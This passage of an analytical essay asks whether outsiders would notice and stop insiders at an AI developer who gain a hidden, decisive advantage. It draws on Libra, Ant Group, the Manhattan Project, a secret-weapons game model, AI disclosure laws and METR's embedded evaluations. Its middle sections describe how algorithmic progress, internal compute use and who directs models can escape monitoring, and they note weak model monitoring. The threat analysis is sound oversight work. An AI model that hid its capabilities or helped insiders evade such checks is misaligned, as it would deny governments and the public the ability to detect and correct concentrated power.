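Governments reacted in much the same way. On the day of the announcement, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and Maxine Waters, who chaired the US House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on it. According to CoinDesk, the association then spent most of its time scaling back its plans in response to largely hostile reactions from governments around the world. In April 2020 it shifted towards coins tied to single currencies. It later renamed the project Diem and moved it to the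 United States.

None of this was enough, and by January 2022 the project was unravelling and its backers were considering a sale (Fortune, 2022). On 31 January it announced that it would wind down (Sharma, 2022, *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*). A California bank bought the technology for less than $200 million, according to Finance Watch. No government had formally banned Libra, but it had failed to get the agreement it needed from regulators.

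China curbed Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma controlled, even faster. Ant applied in August 2020 to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The $35 billion sale would have been the world's largest (Chen and Frost, 2020, *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*) and would have made Ant more valuable than any of China's four big state-owned banks (Fortune, 2020). In late October Ma publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. They summoned him and Ant's top executives, and on 3 November, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

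The official reason, given in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), was that changes in financial regulation meant Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. The investment researcher Anne Stevenson-Yang told Fortune (2020) that the regulators were "telling Jack Ma what his place is". Both explanations could be true. Ant had no warning and was still confirming guests for its party a few hours before the suspension.

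Regulators then made Ant restructure, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company.

| Case | Dominance or plan visible | Organised opposition | First binding limit | Power ended or under control | Visible to first limit | Visible to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1765 | 1772 | 1773 | 1858 | 8 years | 93 years |
| Standard Oil | 1878 | 1880 | 1892 | 1911 | 14 years | 33 years |
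| Google search (US) | 2009 | 2011 | 2025 | Not yet | 16 years | 17 years so far |
| Libra | June 2019 | June 2019 | No formal ban | January 2022 | None | 31 months |
| Ant Group | August 2020 | November 2020 | November 2020 | January 2023 | 10 weeks | 28 months |

Opponents of Standard Oil and Google organised within about two years, but then needed another 12 and 14 years, respectively, to get a binding limit. Most of that delay came before anyone with enough authority decided to sue. Standard's break-up came five years after the federal suit, and Google's final judgment also took about five.

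The fast cases were also easier. Regulators stopped Facebook and Ant from taking a new step, whereas Parliament and the US courts had to take away power that a company already had. With Ant, blocking the share sale took ten weeks, but loosening Ma's hold on the existing business took more than two years. Ant had also been one of China's two main payment companies for years before 2020, so its case was slow too if measured from when it gained that position.

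These lags probably understate how long it usually takes, because a company that nobody ever challenged has no lag to measure.

### What made the fast responses fast

Facebook and Ant had to disclose their plans in advance. Facebook needed partners and users, so it published its design a year before the intended launch. Ant had to issue a prospectus because it was selling shares to the public. Opponents could therefore object before the plans took effect. Rockefeller's trust, by contrast, had been running for six years before outsiders saw the agreement behind it.

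Both plans also needed permission, so delay worked against the companies. In an antitrust case, the government has to prove that a company broke the law, and the company can usually carry on in the meantime, as Google did for five years. A company that needs a licence or a listing has to wait for it, and officials can stop the company by doing nothing. The need for permission also makes a coalition much easier to form. Facebook needed many governments to approve Libra, and those that wanted to keep it out didn't have to agree on a common policy, because each could refuse it at home.

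Finally, each plan threatened an authority that knew what it stood to lose and had the power to respond. Few powers matter more to central banks and finance ministries than control of money, which Pistor called "the crown jewel of state sovereignty". In China, the regulators Ma had criticised could act against Ant's share sale within days.

That third condition seems to be essential. In 2007 Google was buying DoubleClick, an advertising technology company. The purchase was public and needed antitrust clearance, but no powerful authority thought its own position was at risk, and the FTC cleared it. In 2025 a judge found that Google had used its hold over online advertising to force publishers to use the software that came with DoubleClick.

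Officials could move against Ant in days because they had wide discretion and no court was likely to stop them, but the same discretion could also let them protect a company they favoured. A government's power to halt an AI developer overnight therefore protects against the developer's insiders only if they haven't captured the government.

An AI developer that keeps its strongest model for its own use doesn't announce a launch, and it doesn't need anyone's permission unless a law requires it. The Libra and Ant cases are therefore better evidence of how governments might respond to a public product or a share sale than of how they would respond to insiders who keep a leading model to themselves.

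### Power and conduct

In the two American cases, opponents had to show illegal conduct, because the Sherman Act doesn't forbid a company to be a monopoly. In the Google case, Mehta distinguished exclusionary conduct, which was illegal, from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historical accident", which was not. Google relies on the same distinction in its appeal, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks the antitrust laws, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The government replies that paying to shut out competitors isn't competition on the merits.

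This is a serious gap for AI, because a developer that pulled far ahead through better researchers or models would have broken no antitrust law, however large its lead. Enforcers would have to find some misconduct or use a different law, and even then the remedy would have to fit the offence. Mehta applied a rule that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and he found too little proof to justify making Google sell Chrome. The Standard Oil judges also ruled on conduct, but their remedy targeted the company's power directly by breaking it up.

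The opponents of Libra and Ant were mostly worried about power. Finance ministers and legislators turned against Libra before Facebook had issued a coin, so their action was strictly preventive. Finance Watch, itself a civil-society group, gives such groups part of the credit, but regulators had the decisive power. Almost all the action against Ant came from financial regulators, who officially cited listing rules rather than Ma's influence.

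Parliament began supervising the East India Company in the 1770s, in response to the company's misrule and looming bankruptcy. In 1858 it removed the company from government altogether, after a rebellion had shown how badly this arrangement could fail.

### Would a company that tried to rule meet more resistance?

One objection to drawing lessons about AI from Standard Oil or Google is that these companies wanted to sell oil and advertising, not replace the government, so the government had no reason to hurry. Insiders who tried to seize a country would immediately face soldiers and police as well as antitrust lawyers. Libra is good evidence for this view, since resistance began the day a company sought a power that states keep for themselves.

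Ruling over people is not enough to bring a company down quickly. The best evidence is the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled millions of people for 93 years.

But the company didn't rule the people best placed to stop it. Parliament could have ended the company's rule at any time, and many of its members were shareholders. The Indian states that fought the company mostly did so one at a time and lost, for reasons much like those that defeated the early coalitions against Napoleon. The case shows that a company can rule for a very long time when the authority above it shares in the profits and other people bear the burden. It doesn't show that a government would be as patient with a company that was trying to take the government's own power.

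The best comparison for an AI developer would depend on whom its insiders threatened. If they moved against their own government, officials would have strong reason to react as finance ministers did to Libra, provided they noticed the threat in time. If the insiders included the head of state, or if foreigners bore most of the harm, the East India Company would be a closer comparison.

The objection also depends on everyone being able to recognise an attempt to rule. In 1765 the company took over Bengal's taxes through a grant that formally made it the Mughal emperor's tax collector, and it left the local ruler, the nawab, on his throne.

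## Whether outsiders would notice a hidden AI advantage

Nobody can organise against a rise in power they haven't noticed. The threat of opposition can make a rise harder to notice, because insiders who expect others to stop them have a reason to hide their progress.

### Secret weapons and early strikes

States face the same problem when one of them might be building a powerful weapon in secret. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2016), analyse it with a model that they first published in 2014, with the American invasion of Iraq in mind. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One state, the investor, can pay for weapons that will take effect later. The other, the watcher, can attack before they do. (Debs and Monteiro call them the target and the deterrer.)

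The moves come in this order:

1. The investor secretly decides whether to pay a cost *k* for new weapons, which will be ready only in the second period.
2. The watcher receives intelligence. If the investor is building weapons, the intelligence exposes this with probability *p*. If it isn't, there is never a false alarm.
3. The watcher either attacks or offers the investor a share of the prize. It offers just as much as the investor could expect to get by fighting.
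4. If there was no war, any new weapons arrive, and the investor gets a better offer in the second period because it is stronger. A war in the first period stops the weapons from arriving.

The outcome depends on how *k* and *p* compare with the power shift, *S*, and the cost of war, *c*. The power shift is what the investor would gain from having the weapons. If the investor expects *v*₀ from a war now and *v*₁ from a war with the new weapons, then *S* = δ(*v*₁ − *v*₀), where δ is the weight both states give to the second period. The cost of war is the part of the prize that fighting would destroy. If the watcher expects *u*₀ from a war now, then *c* = 1 − *v*₀ − *u*₀.

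The key inequalities are:

- *S* > *k*: the weapons are worth their cost if nobody interferes.
- *S* > *c*: the watcher would rather fight than let a programme it has discovered succeed.
- (1 − *p*)*S* > *k*: the weapons are worth their cost even after allowing for the chance of exposure.

If the shift is larger than both costs, full visibility prevents both the weapons and the war. An investor that started a programme would pay *k* and then be attacked before the weapons arrived, so it doesn't start one. The watcher knows this and has no reason to attack.

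If intelligence is poor enough that (1 − *p*)*S* > *k*, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. A watcher that trusted every quiet report would tempt the investor to build in secret and finish before the watcher could stop it. But an investor that always built would give the watcher reason to attack every time, which would make building a waste of money. In equilibrium, the investor builds with probability 1/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*/*c*]. The watcher always attacks if it finds a programme. After a quiet report, it keeps the peace with probability *k*/[(1 − *p*)*S*] and otherwise attacks. Some of those attacks hit an investor that has built nothing, because a well-hidden programme produces the same quiet report as no programme.

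As an invented example, suppose the investor could expect to win 0.2 of the prize in a war now and 0.7 in a war with the weapons, and that δ is 0.8. The power shift is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose also that war destroys 0.2 of the prize and the weapons cost 0.05. If the watcher has a 50% chance of exposing a programme, the investor builds 67% of the time (1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 2)). When the watcher detects nothing, it keeps the peace 25% of the time (0.05/0.2). Overall, it attacks in 83% of cases, and 30% of its attacks are mistakes, made when the investor has not built the weapons.

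| Chance of exposing a programme | Investor builds | Watcher attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken | Weapons arrive unopposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 30% | 8% |
| 80% | 83% | 79% | 8% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | None | 0% |

The numbers in this example make war unrealistically common, but the pattern is general. Better intelligence makes attacks rarer and much less likely to be mistaken, but it doesn't deter the investor until it is very good. Raising the chance of exposure from 50% to 80% makes secret building *more* common, because the watcher is more reassured when it finds nothing and the investor takes advantage. Building stops only when the chance of exposure is above 87.5%, and then the attacks stop too. Moderately good monitoring of AI developers might likewise bring only a small share of the benefits of full visibility.

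Seeing the build-up also doesn't help the watcher if war would be too destructive to be worth fighting. If war destroyed 0.5 of the prize, more than the shift of 0.4, the investor would build openly and the watcher would accept it. A government that relied on a developer's models for its own defence could be in that position.

Debs and Monteiro also study a longer game, in which the investor can try again some time after an attack. Attacking is then less attractive if it delays the investor only briefly. The watcher might instead pay the investor not to build, but this can fail even when both sides are patient, because the more the watcher has to pay, the more it gains from a war that would end both the threat and the payments.

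### What the model leaves out

The political scientist David Lake replied to the article on Duck of Minerva. He called the model a useful addition but thought it missed much of what went wrong in Iraq. By 2002 nearly everyone in the Bush administration was certain that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. In Lake's account, Saddam Hussein deliberately left it unclear whether he had such weapons, rather than simply failing to prove his innocence, because he also had to deter Iran and Iraq's Shia majority. The administration also gave little thought to how hard it would be to govern Iraq after the invasion, so it badly underestimated the burden of going to war.

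The need to address several audiences seems especially relevant to AI, because a developer wants investors to think its unreleased models are astonishing and regulators to think they are manageable. Its claims about its own strength are therefore poor evidence that it is strong or weak, and a government could become firmly convinced of something false.

Some of the model's assumptions fit insiders and a government well. Insiders would need time to turn better AI models into power over other people, during which others could act, and insiders who feared intervention would have a reason to hide their advantage. A foreign government, which can't send inspectors, is quite similar to the watcher in the model.

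A home government has better options, because it doesn't have to choose between attacking and trusting. It can demand documents, question staff under oath or put an inspector in the building. These steps raise the chance of exposure and do far less damage than a war. But the model's watcher is also a single actor that wants to stop the investor, and a government captured by the insiders may not want to.

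The model's assumption that there are no false alarms fits AI developers badly. At least in the model, a state with no weapons programme can look innocent. But every leading AI developer buys chips, trains stronger AI systems and uses them privately for a while before selling them. A company whose leaders want to seize power would do most of the same things as one whose leaders want to sell software, so a government acting on these signs would make more mistakes than the model predicts.

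The model's assumption about the cost of investing fits AI even less well. In the model, an investor whose programme is exposed loses only the *k* it spent, and that loss is the only deterrent. But better AI earns money long before anyone uses it to take power, so *k* may well be negative. Insiders would then lose nothing by trying, even if they were sure that someone would find out. To deter them, a government would have to add a penalty, such as removing the managers responsible or revoking the company's licence to operate. Insiders may also never make the secret decision that the watcher is looking for, because they could build stronger models for ordinary commercial reasons and only later realise that they could use them to take power.

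### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is probably the best historical test of whether people can hide a large technical lead. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the government took extensive measures to keep it secret.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission altogether. They had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build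 one too.

Soviet intelligence already knew more than Flyorov did. In the autumn of 1941 it obtained British papers that judged a uranium bomb feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British project, began passing on secrets that year. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, and in 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the laboratory, separately gave them information about it. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin had known about the project for years.

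As a senator investigating waste in military spending in 1943, Harry Truman asked about the Manhattan Project's huge plants. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave them alone, and he did. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after he had become president. German physicists interned in England after Germany's surrender could hardly believe the news of Hiroshima.

Secrecy therefore failed against a foreign government that had agents inside the project, but it worked against an enemy that had none and against a senator whose job was to ask questions. An AI developer's lead could likewise be hidden from some outsiders and not others. A foreign intelligence service might know about an internal model that the legislators who oversee the company had never heard of.

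Early notice also helped the Soviet Union less than one might expect. It began a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in early 1943, while it was fighting for survival and had very little uranium. Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American one and more than seven years after Flyorov's letter. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. The knowledge helped them copy the American project but never allowed them to stop it. Copying worked because four years proved too short for the United States to make its lead permanent.

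The Americans were in turn poor at judging Soviet progress. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first bomb. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris days after the explosion, so the United States detected the finished weapon quickly even though it had misjudged the research behind it.

Flyorov's inference from the silence of American physicists would be harder to repeat with AI. Their silence was informative because they had been publishing freely until then. For commercial reasons, AI companies gradually stopped publishing their most valuable methods, so by 2026 outsiders could learn almost nothing from one more unpublished method.

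### What outsiders can and can't see

Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a developer, because large-scale AI needs buildings, electricity and money.

| Sign | What outsiders can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Their size and how fast they are growing, from satellite images and planning documents | What the computers inside are doing |
| Electricity | Roughly how many chips a site could run | Whether the chips are training models, serving customers or doing research |
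| Chip purchases | How much computing power the company is adding | How efficiently it uses that power |
| Revenue | How much people pay for its released models | What its unreleased models can do |
| Hiring | Which skills it wants | Whether fewer vacancies mean that AI is doing the work or that business is slow |
| Published results | A minimum level of ability | How far its best private results go beyond it |

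A developer could hardly hide that it was one of the leaders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin of things Anthropic had done in the past year that he considered worrying. The list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's model Claude now "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that all of this was ordinary business. He may be right. Even when the signs are visible, people can agree on the facts, as Calvin and Amodei do, and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

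The things that matter most for the worry about insiders are much harder to see. One is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same chips. If a developer secretly found a way to train equally good models with a third of the usual computing power, it would gain as much as if it had tripled its training chips, but satellite images would show nothing new. By Forethought's figures, the whole field makes about that much progress every year, so the discovery would put the developer roughly a year ahead in methods.

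Internal use of computing power is also mostly invisible to outsiders. A company with a million chips might use 30% of them for its own research and the rest for customers. If it raised the research share to 60%, it would double its research computing power without ordering more chips or using much more electricity. Outsiders might suspect such a shift if the company's capacity kept growing while its sales didn't, or if it started turning customers away. But a chip shortage or a failed product could produce the same signs.

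People outside a company cannot directly observe who directs its AI models. A data centre uses the same amount of electricity whether its million AI workers serve the whole company or one executive. Outsiders would need internal records or a source inside the company to learn who has access to the models, what those users ask for and whether anyone else can see their instructions.

Sometimes a company tells the public about a hidden model, as Anthropic did with Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's own capabilities index, but the uncertainty was wide and Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. If a company doesn't intend to release a model, it may itself have only a rough idea of what the model can do.

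### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 goes furthest in covering internal models. Since January 2026, it has required developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Because these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, the state might learn that a developer has a dangerous internal model while rival companies, other governments and voters do not.

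New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow the Californian law closely, gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It was due to take effect in January 2027, so it imposed no duties in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and give regulators technical information. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but they mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market. According to the Act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes should be exempt unless it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A developer that kept its best model for internal use could therefore argue that the duties didn't apply to that model.

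These laws rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its older voluntary safety policy, and Calvin complained that the framework contains nothing binding about internal models. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. A company can evidently meet its legal duty to publish a framework and still be fairly free to decide what it does internally.

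None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the public what its best internal model can do, or to name the people who can use it without safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 the most detailed outside knowledge of internal models came from voluntary agreements rather than from these laws, much of it through METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

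METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion, but it had seen material that the public had not. A reader with only the published report would have had to trust Anthropic.

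On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further by giving a team of six from METR access much like an employee's. Companies including Anthropic had recently pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under an accord with the White House, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for a Ukrainian technology site that the METR staff have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators keep inside large banks.

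In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that one of them linked to communication with METR.

These arrangements are weaker than bank examination, because a bank can't send its examiner home. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant that close to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons to doubt that METR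 could stop Anthropic, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could notice a hidden advantage, which requires access and honesty more than legal power. Insiders planning to abuse their position could end that access first, but the sudden end of METR's reports would itself be a warning, as the disappearance of fission research from journals was for Flyorov.

METR's reviews that autumn show how much outsiders miss when they rely on published documents. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report and didn't yet have employee-like access. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough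 to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which raised a similar complaint. Anthropic had completely removed one incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that the company could have published a less specific version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

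Two weeks after the October review, METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup could put a developer far ahead without outsiders noticing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it had described in October.

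Anthropic's reason for redacting the material is sensible, since publishing its methods would help competitors and might speed up everyone's research. But the redactions give outsiders the least detail about the progress that would matter most to a counter-coalition. Outsiders still know that the redacted material exists and that Anthropic thinks it would help its rivals.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to leaving such evidence to the judgment of a few experts. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop proper standards while the evidence is hidden. An auditor can check a company's accounts privately because accountants already agree on how to interpret them. METR had no such agreement to rely on in November. Much of the redacted evidence had several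 plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure what to make of it. Even people with very good access may therefore fail to recognise a large lead.

Reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it described. That delay would be acceptable at the pace of recent years, but Davidson thinks fully automated research might deliver three years' worth of progress in four months. A warning that took as long as METR's review could then reach the public after that progress had been made.

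Even an early warning might concern the wrong danger. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic mainly examined whether AI models might act against the company's wishes and how much they were speeding up its research. The report METR reviewed has a section on deliberately engineered misalignment, which is close to Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties. But an executive with exclusive access could also misuse a model that did exactly what it was told, and an evaluator would have to watch the executive as well as the model to notice.

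## Whether a response could come in time

People who notice a developer's lead still need time to respond, and how much time they would have depends on how quickly the lead turns into power. A 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, began a long debate about this.

### The case for a decisive lead

In 2019, some people expected a "soft takeoff", in which AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. The comparison came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. People who cited him thought that many projects would advance together, trading and stealing each other's technology, and that coalitions would offset any advantage the leader still had. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the speed but rejected the conclusion, seeing at least a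 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate the world.

The argument goes like this:

1. In the industrial era, a great power whose technology was 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the rest of the world.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) would be worth as much as those 30 years.
3. An AI project could build up a lead of that length and keep it by hoarding its discoveries.
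4. One project could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, even with many competitors and no sudden breakthrough.

To support the first step, Kokotajlo guessed that if the whole of 1939 Germany had arrived in 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world. He also pointed out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. One reader objected that the German army would have run out of fuel, because the Europe of 1910 couldn't produce enough for it. Another noted that the 30-year figure comes from countries that already made up a sizeable part of the world, while an AI project spending a billion dollars a year made up about a hundred-thousandth of it. Kokotajlo answered with Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled the country three years later. But Cortés's conquest owed a lot to the many thousands of local enemies of the Aztecs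 who sided with him.

For the third step, a project doesn't need to discover more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year and nine competitors make 10 each. The competitors make 90 in total, but if each keeps its discoveries secret, the leader still gains two a year on each of them. Published research doesn't help them catch up, because the leader can read it too.

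Kokotajlo considered two ways a project's hoarded technology might get out. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he doubted that they would become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research had sped up. A project might also have to sell its technology to pay its bills, but AI companies could already run at a loss for years. At the time, DeepMind was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, which Kokotajlo attributed to technology leaking much more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

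### Coalitions, companies and nations

In the invented example, even a coalition of two of the nine competitors could out-discover the leader. If they pooled their discoveries, and those discoveries didn't overlap, they would have 20 new ones a year, compared with the leader's 12.

Kokotajlo gave two replies to this objection. First, he thought AI research depended heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face, which is hard to arrange across rival organisations, whereas countries can join an embargo without working closely together. Second, a coalition that did manage it would itself be another project, and might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion that followed, he added that a coalition would need to keep its discoveries from the leader. Secrets would be harder to keep across many organisations than inside one company, so he expected a successful coalition to concentrate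 control in a few hands. He thought two or three blocs of similar strength were more likely than one grand alliance.

If the worry is about insiders, a coalition that overtook them would have stopped them, even if it produced new insiders who needed watching. The argument about gifted people is also weaker now. Christiano replied at the time that progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software. Anthropic's computing deals, worth $500 billion by Calvin's count, suggest that Christiano was largely right about what developers need. Governments or companies could pool chips by contract much more easily than they could merge research teams.

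Christiano's main objection was that a company has to buy what it needs from the rest of the economy. One that refuses to sell its best technology earns less, buys fewer chips and falls behind competitors that do sell. A project with more computing power than all the others combined would have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought of a project that size as a coalition of states rather than a company. But he accepted that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen faster if technological progress sped up.

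Both men thought that a nation could do it, so their disagreement was narrower than it first looked. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax a booming economy to fund a project that kept everything secret.

Developers have since found a way around part of Christiano's objection. They sell access to their models but keep secret how they made them, so they can earn money and hoard at the same time. They still lose sales if they withhold their strongest models, but a company with large revenues from its second-best model may be able to afford that for quite a while.

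### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote that his original argument had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has that its competitors don't. The other is the clock-time lead, which is how many months or years behind the competitors are.

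If all projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Similarly, if two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first.

Now suppose the leader produces only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public research. Kokotajlo compared this research to a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the second car is now moving much faster and needs far less time to cover it.

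| | At 50 ideas a year | At 500 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| How long a lead of 100 ideas lasts | 2 years | About 10 weeks |
| Ideas needed for a 3-year lead | 150 | 1,500 |
| Ideas needed for a 30-year lead | 1,500 | 15,000 |

If a project has hoarded 100 ideas and adds none, its lead falls from two years to about ten weeks when research becomes ten times faster. A three-year lead at the new pace would take 1,500 ideas, as many as a 30-year lead took before. The second step of the original argument shortened the required lead but did not account for the same speed-up shortening the lead a project already had. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one had been in the twentieth century.

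One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. In that case, 100 secret ideas would be as useful in a conflict at the faster pace as at the slower one, but the leader would have only ten weeks to use them before a competitor had them too. The shorter lead helps opponents who can catch up by doing their own research, but not a court or a parliament, which would have ten weeks to act instead of two years.

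The correction also depends on most progress being available to everyone. AI companies publish much less of their research than they did when Kokotajlo wrote it, and AI systems working inside a company make discoveries that outsiders may never hear about. This brings the situation closer to the two cars without a wind. If the leader speeds up and its competitors don't, its lead also grows when measured in time. A developer that works at double speed for a year while its nearest competitor continues at the old speed adds a year to its lead, measured at the competitor's pace.

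Kokotajlo only partly gave up the conclusion. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage.

### What may not speed up

A commenter on the review suggested that research might accelerate much more than the processes that spread its results. Suppose a serious leak happens once a year and reveals everything the leader has hoarded. A leader that produces 50 ideas a year never has more than 50 secrets, but one that produces 500 can have 500 before the next leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would lengthen leads, but was unsure whether it would offset their automatic shrinking.

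Politics may lag in the same way, because ministers would have no more time than before and courts would still have to hear both sides. If research became ten times faster, a bill that takes six months to pass would still take about six months. In that time, developers would make as much progress as they previously made in five years.

A single theft could matter more than how often leaks occur. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and maybe the finished model itself. Either theft could undo years of hoarding. The thief would still need enough chips to use what it stole, and time to understand it. The Soviet Union had a stolen description of the plutonium bomb and still needed four years to test its own. A delay that long would be far too long if the leader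 needed only one year.

### A timing test

The fifth premise, that opponents act in time, comes down to one comparison:

noticing + agreeing + acting < the time insiders need to get beyond opponents' reach

For both the insiders and their opponents, the clock starts when power begins to shift. The insiders are beyond reach once their opponents have no way left to stop them. Having the best model isn't enough for that, because they could have an enormous technical lead and still depend on a power station that the government can switch off.

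The table uses three versions of the response. They are illustrations rather than estimates, although some numbers come from real cases. The historical version roughly follows the Google search case. The emergency version assumes that noticing takes 16 weeks, the time METR took to publish its review of Anthropic's July models, and that governments then move about as fast as they ever do. In the last version, AI systems monitor the developer continuously and help officials prepare their response.

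| Response | Noticing | Agreeing | Acting | Total | In time if insiders need 3 years? | 1 year? | 16 weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 2 years | 9 years | 5 years | 16 years | No | No | No |
| Emergency | 16 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 24 weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aided by AI | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A response at the historical pace would come too late even if insiders needed the full three years at the top of Kokotajlo's range. This comparison is a little unfair to governments, because opponents only need a temporary order in time to stop the insiders from going further, and the trial can come later.

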